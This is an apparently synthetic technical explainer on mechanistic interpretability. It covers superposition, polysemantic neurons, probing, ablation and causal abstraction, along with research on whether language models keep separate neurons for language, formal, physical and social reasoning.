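# Reasoning Concepts Inside Language Models: How They Are Represented and Whether Decision Features Can Be Isolated

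## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and modules

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. After enough training, such models also do work that looks like reasoning, such as explaining why an engine failed, comparing diagnoses or planning a route. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the numbers inside a network produce this behaviour. For reasoning, a large part of the problem is finding where the network represents concepts such as "cause" or "plan". If a concept has its own part of the network, someone could find that part, read it and switch it off. If the concept is spread over thousands of units that also do much other work, switching it off would disrupt that work too.

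A model's written explanation of its answer can leave out steps that led to the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing the internal computation may reveal these steps and so help people oversee AI systems.

### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. At every token position the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. A layer adds to it twice. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, and its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. With r for the residual stream, a for what attention adds and m for what the MLP adds, layer i computes

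rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r₀ is the embedding. From the final value the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token likelier to come next. The numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position, for a given input, are its activations there.

Neurons are part of a language model's MLP blocks. Each block expands its input vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number (roughly, one that keeps positive values and moves negative ones close to zero), and compresses the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) lists 12 layers of 3,072 neurons for the smallest GPT-2, or about 37,000 in total, and 80 layers of 28,672 for LLaMA-2-70B, or about 2.3 million. The smallest GPT-2 dates from 2019, and much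 of this research still uses it for experiments.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The explainer *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons. If its activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many contexts that involve cats, the arrow from zero to that point is a "cat" direction. The dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how far a new activation lies along a direction. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. A subspace is a set of directions that belong together, and it need not line up with any axis, like the plane of a sheet of paper held at a slant in a room.

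There is little reason to study the individual axes of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform every residual stream vector and undo the transformation in the weights that read it. The model would behave exactly as before, but the coordinates would be entirely different. Neurons differ because each one applies the nonlinear function to its own number. This encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but does not guarantee that they will. Such a set of axes is called a "privileged basis".

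Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of axes matters by finding which parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, suffice to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). A sufficient set of neurons was about 100 times smaller than a sufficient set of coordinates from the MLP block's output, which is computed from the neurons' activations by one matrix multiplication. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 of them reproduced nearly all of the behaviour.

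### Polysemanticity and superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the term is hard to define. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include "cat plus car", while counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a network has discovered and people have not. They tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They also assume that features are directions, so when features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions.

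Neurons often do not correspond one to one with features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The same mismatch between neurons and features occurs in language models. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

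Superposition is an explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Earlier interpretability papers had suggested it, and Elhage and colleagues developed it into a detailed theory. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too.

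The demonstration uses a very small network. Its input is a list x of feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then computes a reconstruction, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and b is a learned constant offset. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

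With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on the sparsity S. When features are always active, it stores only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stores more than two, because every overlap between features increases the loss, and the benefit of storing an extra feature never makes up for it.

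### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to check by hand has three features, "hypothesis", "cause" and "plan", and two dimensions. Put their directions at 120 degrees to one another, each of length 1:

- hypothesis = (1, 0)
- cause = (−0.5, 0.87)
- plan = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −0.5. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

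| Active at strength 1 | Readouts (hypothesis, cause, plan) | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| hypothesis | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| hypothesis and cause | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is all negative, so the cut-off removes it and the feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, each reduces the other's output, and both are recovered at half strength. Doubling the output would correct this, but a feature active alone would then be recovered at twice its strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

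Sparsity determines how often the bad rows of the table occur. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the network recovers those perfectly. If each is active half the time, the figure falls to 43%, so the network garbles most of them. Elhage and colleagues show that this triangle is the best two-dimensional layout for three equally important and equally sparse features. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the likely candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

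The example also shows where polysemanticity would come from. If the two dimensions are neurons, the second neuron's value rises for "cause", falls for "plan", and does not change for "hypothesis". The neuron therefore has no single meaning, even though each of the three features has a definite direction.

The example assumes that features occur independently, which is doubtful for reasoning concepts because hypotheses and causes tend to appear together. In the toy networks, features that occur together get perpendicular directions when there are enough dimensions, and features that exclude each other get opposite directions. If large models behave the same way, "hypothesis" is more likely to share dimensions with something that rarely appears beside it, such as a quantity in a recipe, than with "cause".

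### Does superposition explain real neurons?

Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the toy model rests on the assumptions that concepts are sparse and that they far outnumber the neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. One example, from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is a small network that must multiply x by y. It can do this by computing approximations to (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons respond to both x and y, even though the problem has only two quantities, too few to require superposition.

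Ait Hou and Hwa examined the possibility that a neuron active for both "lender" and "riverside" is really responding to the word "bank". They compared pairs of sentences in which the same word has different meanings with pairs in which different words share a meaning. Across nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap in neuron activity than a shared meaning did. Responses to shared words explain only a small part of the apparent polysemanticity, though. In GPT-2, correcting for them reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons that the standard score had flagged, which Ait Hou and Hwa describe as a conservative lower bound.

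In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, whose earlier work had helped establish the standard picture, challenged it much more broadly. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he denies that superposition caused the classic polysemantic neurons. He argues that a neuron starts with one job and picks up related ones during training, so that a neuron for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that his new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with the 1.7% he had managed to interpret in 2023.

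The two GPT-2 figures measure different things, as thezvi also notes of the jump from 1.7% to 90%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Other researchers still treat polysemanticity as widespread in language models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that its method uncovers meanings that one-pass explanations miss.

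Hindustan Times reports another of Nanda's worries, which seems more serious for reasoning features. A neuron's main function does not fully describe what it does, because the same neuron may mean something else when it fires in combination with others. A concept like "plan" could be represented entirely by such combinations, and an audit of neurons' main functions would miss it.

### Spread out, shared, separable

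The term "distributed representation" can mean different things. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition using the example of coloured shapes. If a network has some neurons for colours and others for shapes, a red circle activates one of each. This is composition, because several features represent the object but each feature still has its own neuron. In superposition, the features themselves overlap.

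For a feature such as "plan", we need to find out how many units carry it, how many other features those units carry, and whether we can disrupt the computation that uses it while leaving others intact. A computation is modular if we can disrupt it separately because it has neurons or a subspace largely to itself. A computation can be spread across many units and still be modular, as an example with just two neurons can show.

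Suppose "hypothesis" raises both neurons equally, and "plan" raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature uses both neurons, so silencing either neuron corrupts both readouts. But the two directions are at right angles, so subtracting the activation's component along "hypothesis" doesn't change the readout for "plan" or affect any later computation that reads only "plan". The code is therefore modular in its directions, even though it is distributed and its neurons are polysemantic. Olah mentions rotated codes like this one but sets them aside as trivial. They are trivial geometrically, but they would still badly mislead someone who examines a model neuron by neuron.

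Under superposition, subtracting one feature's direction can also partly weaken other features. In the earlier triangle example, subtracting the "hypothesis" direction lowers the readout of an active "cause" from 1 to 0.75. A feature with its own neuron is easy to locate, but if a dozen unrelated computations use that neuron's output, the feature can't be removed without disrupting them.

Word identity is a partial example of modularity. Ait Hou and Hwa could identify the word GPT-2 was processing from every group of neurons they tried, with about 85% accuracy, so the information is widely spread. Yet in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, removing only 20 dimensions, at most 1% of the activation space, reduced the excess overlap due to shared words by 37–51%. Full modularity would also require the model to keep its other abilities after those dimensions are removed.

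In another experiment, they set the GPT-2 neurons most selective for one sense of a word to their average values. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and fell by 0.10 on sentences with a second sense. When they did the same to the neurons most selective for the second sense, perplexity rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the first. Doing this to randomly chosen neurons changed perplexity on the two senses by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 rise is clearly larger than the changes random neurons produce.

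### What "a planning feature" could mean

Even a clean, separable direction that is reliably active around plans could be one of several different things. It could detect text about planning, and be active on "she drew up a schedule for the week" whether or not the model has anything to plan. It could represent the content of a plan. For example, a model giving directions may represent "cross the bridge" before it has written the first turn. Or it could be part of the operation of planning, which is generating possible routes, comparing them and choosing one, regardless of what the routes are. The same distinctions apply to causality, hypotheses and decisions.

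| | Text about it | Content | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | "because", "led to" | that frost burst this pipe | working out what would have happened without the frost |
| Hypotheses | "perhaps", "suppose that" | that the patient has malaria, held with some confidence | changing that confidence when a test result arrives |
| Planning | "schedule", "first we will" | the route over the bridge | generating and comparing routes |
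| Decisions | a story about someone choosing | the option the model is about to take | selecting one option from several |

This distinction matters for experiments because removing each component should affect a model differently. A model without its detector of planning talk might misread a passage about schedules but still find good routes. Removing the content of a particular plan should make the model take a different route or fail on that one problem. Removing the planning operation should make it do badly on every problem that requires finding a route, including those whose wording never mentions a plan.

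The triangle example is about storage, so it applies to detectors and contents. Operations are harder to put in superposition. Elhage and colleagues got a toy network to compute absolute values in superposition, but *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a proof by Adler and Shavit that such computation requires more neurons than storage. For a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m outputs in superposition needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. N neurons can therefore compute at most roughly N² such outputs, whereas the number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storage grows exponentially with N. An operation also happens between activations, in the weights that turn one into the next, so there may be no single direction that represents it.

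### Tools for finding and testing features

A candidate feature is a unit or direction that someone has proposed as representing a reasoning concept but nobody has tested yet. Researchers mostly use five tools to find and test candidates.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence states a cause. If it succeeds, the information is present in a readable form, but the network may not have a feature for that property. Olah imagines a network with one neuron for every pairing of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would work perfectly there by adding up the red-circle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on, even though the network has no feature for red.

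A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned from many examples. These directions are called SAE features. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations closely from few directions, which does not ensure that each direction matches a feature the model itself uses.

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a set of features that is sparse like an SAE's. Because it describes the computation between two points in the model, rather than the activations at one point as an SAE does, researchers can use it to trace which features gave rise to which.

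Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, or turning selected units up or down, to see how the output changes. Arora and colleagues tried it on questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B carried the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

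Ablation removes a neuron, a direction or a whole subspace, or replaces its value with a neutral one, to see what stops working. Zero is the simplest neutral value, but it can push the model into a state that no real input would produce, so any resulting failure may be weak evidence of what the ablated part does. Many experiments therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the value with its average over a dataset.

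## What it takes to show that a reasoning feature has been isolated

A direction that is active when a model reads passages that weigh a hypothesis is only a candidate for the model's "hypothesis" feature. Before calling that feature isolated, a researcher would want the direction to pass six tests.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: a probe can read the concept from the activations | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
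| Silent: the candidate is inactive where the concept is absent | It does not respond to text in general | Whether it responds to words that tend to accompany the concept |
| Robust: it responds the same way after rewording | It does not depend on particular words | Whether anything later in the model depends on it |
| Necessary: removing it harms the behaviour | The behaviour depends on something in the removed part | Whether the removal took out other things too |
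| Sufficient: adding it produces the behaviour | It can drive the behaviour | Whether it does so when nobody intervenes |
| Selective: other abilities survive its removal | The damage is specific | Whether abilities nobody tested also suffer |

The first three tests only observe the model, while the last three change it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates the difference with refusal, which is when a model declines a request. A successful probe is evidence that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but only an intervention can provide evidence that changing the layer changes refusal, and only under the conditions tested. Papers often describe observational evidence in causal language that only an intervention would justify.

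### Why readability is weak evidence

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task without relying on what the network under study represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned every word one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so "dog" might always be labelled a conjunction. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising each word's label.

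A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe can memorise almost anything. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. The term describes the probe, not whether a model's other abilities are spared. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Parts of speech were slightly easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 at the first). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

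*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Both sides agree that probes need a baseline.

For reasoning, a good control has to rule out any shortcut in the data, which may be something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought would let the model recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. In one control, labels were therefore shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, by an average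 of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a large gap as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. Even so, the model may never use that information.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses a given property. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to read it from BERT's activations, then projected the activations so that the probe no longer worked. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

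Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, they found no reliable relation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction. Removing broad part-of-speech categories from the final layer cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so the damage depended mostly on which directions were removed. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before.

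The random-direction control is essential when many dimensions are removed. To erase grammatical relations such as "subject of", the procedure had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random dimensions also lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties BERT needs, but this comparison supports that claim only weakly.

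Researchers tested whether a removal had taken out more than the intended property by giving the correct labels back and retraining the model's output stage to use them. Word prediction recovered completely when part-of-speech categories were restored, but its accuracy reached only 73.8% when grammatical relations were restored, so removing those relations had also deleted other useful information.

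The average effect of removing a property can hide large differences between cases. When BERT predicted hidden words from their context, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Similarly, a "hypothesis" feature might matter a great deal for medical diagnosis and hardly at all for predicting ordinary text.

### Adding a feature and sparing the rest

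A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing one may not affect the answer, even though either can produce it alone. A direction can also be necessary but not sufficient, if the behaviour needs other inputs too. Steering has another weakness as evidence, because a direction that raises the score of words like "perhaps" will make a model sound as if it is weighing hypotheses.

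Selectivity matters because an intervention could pass the necessity test just by damaging the model so badly that it can't do anything. The *RAVEL* benchmark (2024) scores an intervention on whether it changes the intended attribute and whether it leaves related attributes alone. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the same test to sparse autoencoders, gives the example of making a model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French. Similarly, a selective intervention on a "hypothesis" feature would stop the model from updating its guesses but leave it able to recall facts and do arithmetic.

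Another check is how the feature behaves when the model makes an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. So if a model mistakes a settled fact for a guess, its "hypothesis" feature should be active even though the correct label is "fact".

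### Causal abstraction

Removing a feature shows that it matters, but not what it does. Causal abstraction is a stricter approach. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following, pairs each variable in it with a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

Geiger and colleagues explain interchange interventions with a puzzle from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first two objects match), then B₂ (whether the second two match), and answers "yes" when B₁ = B₂. In an interchange intervention to find B₂ in a network, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of the suspected part with those from a run on another input, and lets the first run continue.

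Suppose the first input is two diamonds and two smiling faces, so both variables are true and the answer is "yes". Copying B₂ from a run with two diamonds, a smile and a frown should change the answer to "no". Copying it from a run with a diamond, a square and two smiling faces should leave the answer at "yes", because the second pair matches there too, even though the correct answer for that input is "no". If the copied part of the network stored only the final answer, both swaps would produce "no", which is wrong for the second.

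Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Below 100%, the abstraction is approximate.

A network can represent a variable without giving it its own neurons. Earlier work had found no set of neurons that matched B₁ or B₂ in a network trained on the puzzle, but Geiger and colleagues report finding both just by rotating the axes of a layer. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates reproduces the algorithm's answers.

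### The objection that flexible maps can match anything

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites activations in new coordinates before the swap. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and turn the result into an activation that gives the required answer. Because the map can run the algorithm itself, the match is not evidence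 of how the network solves the task.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible map, Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were still random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

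Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They reply that a good explanation should also predict what happens on untried inputs. If a child really uses B₁ and B₂, the child should also solve the puzzle with arrows in place of faces. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained often fail such a test. Swap accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. But the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem.

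Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and some features may not be linear.

Linear maps can also appear to find a rule that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map, consisting of a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates, to find a rule that no competent English model follows, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Swaps made with this map in Pythia-1B shifted the verb as the false rule required. The model has one direction that separates men from women and an unrelated one that controls verb number, and the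 map had linked them.

The second case could mislead a researcher more easily. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries into the tens. When the supposed carry feature in Llama 3.1 8B was replaced with its value from a sum without a carry, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81, as the textbook method predicts when the carry is left out. Yet with the two dimensions involved removed, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. The feature was sufficient to change the answer but apparently not necessary for addition. The researchers acknowledge that later layers can sometimes compensate for a removal, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the feature is unnecessary. A high swap score should therefore come with a removal test.

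### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a researcher collects 200 passages that weigh an explanation ("The rash may be measles") and 200 that state facts ("The rash is measles"), and finds a candidate "hypothesis" feature that separates the two sets well.

| Stage | Invented result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets of passages | Active on 92% of the hypotheses and 6% of the facts | It separates these two sets |
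| Recipes and match reports | Active on 3% | It is quiet on unrelated text |
| The hypotheses reworded ("One explanation for the rash is measles, which a blood test would settle") | Active on 19% | It does not follow hypotheses across wordings |
| The same hedging words with no hypothesis ("May I leave early?") | Active on 78% | It mostly follows hedging words |
| Removing it | Diagnosis accuracy falls from 71% to 70%, as it does for a random direction | Nothing suggests that diagnosis depends on it |
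| Adding it | Hedging words appear in 64% of answers, up from 9%, but 97% of the diagnoses stay the same | It can make the model hedge without changing which explanation it prefers |

The candidate feature detects hedged wording and also promotes it in the output. Many researchers would have labelled it a hypothesis feature after the first two stages. The recipes and match reports were too easy a test of whether it stays inactive, because they contain few hedging words. Removing the feature did no measurable harm to diagnosis, so a selectivity test would add little. The results do not show that the model lacks a representation of hypotheses, since something else inside it may be active on the reworded passages.

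### Why a failed search does not show absence

Researchers may look for a feature in the wrong layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did not reduce accuracy when the model could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing this information reduced accuracy somewhat, and the effect was largest in the middle layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT has finished using phrase boundaries before its last layer.

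A model may also represent a concept in a form that the method can't detect. Linear removal leaves non-linear information behind, and Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that later layers recovered a property that had been erased earlier. *RAVEL* cautions that a model may not keep two attributes fully separable. In that case, no feature could change one without changing the other, so researchers could not isolate either concept even though the model has both.

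A search for the carry in addition shows how hard it is to interpret a negative result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used distributed alignment search to look for a carry variable at four layers in two versions of a model. On 64 held-out pairs of four-digit problems, swaps produced the exact predicted answer once in one version and eight times in the other. The carry might be at another layer or in a non-linear form, or 1,024 training pairs might be too few to find it. The models might also add by a method that never computes a carry. The concept would be absent only in that last case, and the failed swaps cannot show which explanation is right.

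## Do kinds of reasoning have their own neurons or subspaces?

A search for a narrow concept like "hypothesis" or "cause" can fail for many reasons. Kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic or working out how someone feels, are much broader. If models use separate neurons or subspaces for them, even fairly crude methods should detect the separation.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In most human brains, largely separate networks of regions support language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds, although some neuroscientists dispute how separate language is. The best evidence for a separation is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms task A but spares task B, and damage to another region does the reverse. Neuroscientists often have to wait for patients with suitable injuries,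 but researchers can disable any set of neurons in an open language model and then restore them.

### Earlier searches

Neuroscientists locate the language network in a person's brain by looking for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that disabling the units they found significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) that the approach gave mixed results for kinds of reasoning.

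Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model, generally no more than 5% of it, that can do a task by itself. To test one, a researcher might run the model on "The keys on the cabinet", for example, but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still continues with "are", the circuit is sufficient for the task.

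Researchers found circuits in five models for ten tasks. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar and word endings, and five concerned its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for form overlapped little with circuits for use, which is consistent with models keeping the two apart. But circuits for different form tasks also overlapped little, so there was no single "language" part. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports more sharing, but it covers only agreement between words, a much narrower group of tasks.

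Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they tested each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on tasks of use, and circuits for use did better on other tasks of use. Two circuits might share few parts and still perform similarly if a small set of shared parts accounts for most of their performance. In that case, comparing only the most important neurons should reveal overlap that comparing whole circuits hides.

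### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues compared the neurons most important for each of 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. They used six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. All six were released in 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind the frontier systems of late 2026.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. One language pair swaps "the key" for "the keys". A social pair changes whether Ali won or lost a competition, which changes how Ali feels. An addition pair might be 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

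The direct way to find the neurons responsible would be to take them one at a time, give each its activation from the other version, and see how far the answer moves. The smallest of the six models has about 1.3 million neurons, so this would take 1.3 million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. The researcher runs the model on both versions and records each neuron's activation, z₁ on the original and z₂ on the alternative. The researcher then computes a slope g for each neuron, which is how much the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one would grow if that neuron's activation rose slightly. The neuron's score is

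score = (z₁ − z₂) × g

Three neurons with invented numbers show how the score works:

| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neuron A scores high because it responds to the changed digit and affects the answer. Neuron B responds to the change but doesn't affect the answer, and neuron C affects the answer equally in both versions, so both score low. The score is approximate because a slope measured for a tiny change may not hold for a large one.

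Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token before the answer, summed them over all pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons (between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model).

### Shared neurons and selective damage

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. When a clustering algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups closely matched the four domains. The important neurons for every domain were mostly in the middle and late layers, and only language neurons were also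 common in early layers.

A high score suggests that a neuron matters but doesn't prove it, so Han and colleagues tested the neurons with ablations. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition, and ran the model on a different task, such as predicting what a short program prints, while replacing those neurons' activations with their values from an alternative version of the program. For example, if the program returns item 4 of a list, "apple", and the alternative returns item 1, "banana", the neurons get their "banana" values. A wrong answer then indicates that neurons important for addition also matter for reading code.

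Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results for each domain were:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
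| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The dissociation is clear for language and formal reasoning, weaker for physical reasoning, and uncertain for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations and dominates the overall average. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average loss of about 19 points instead of 25.9.

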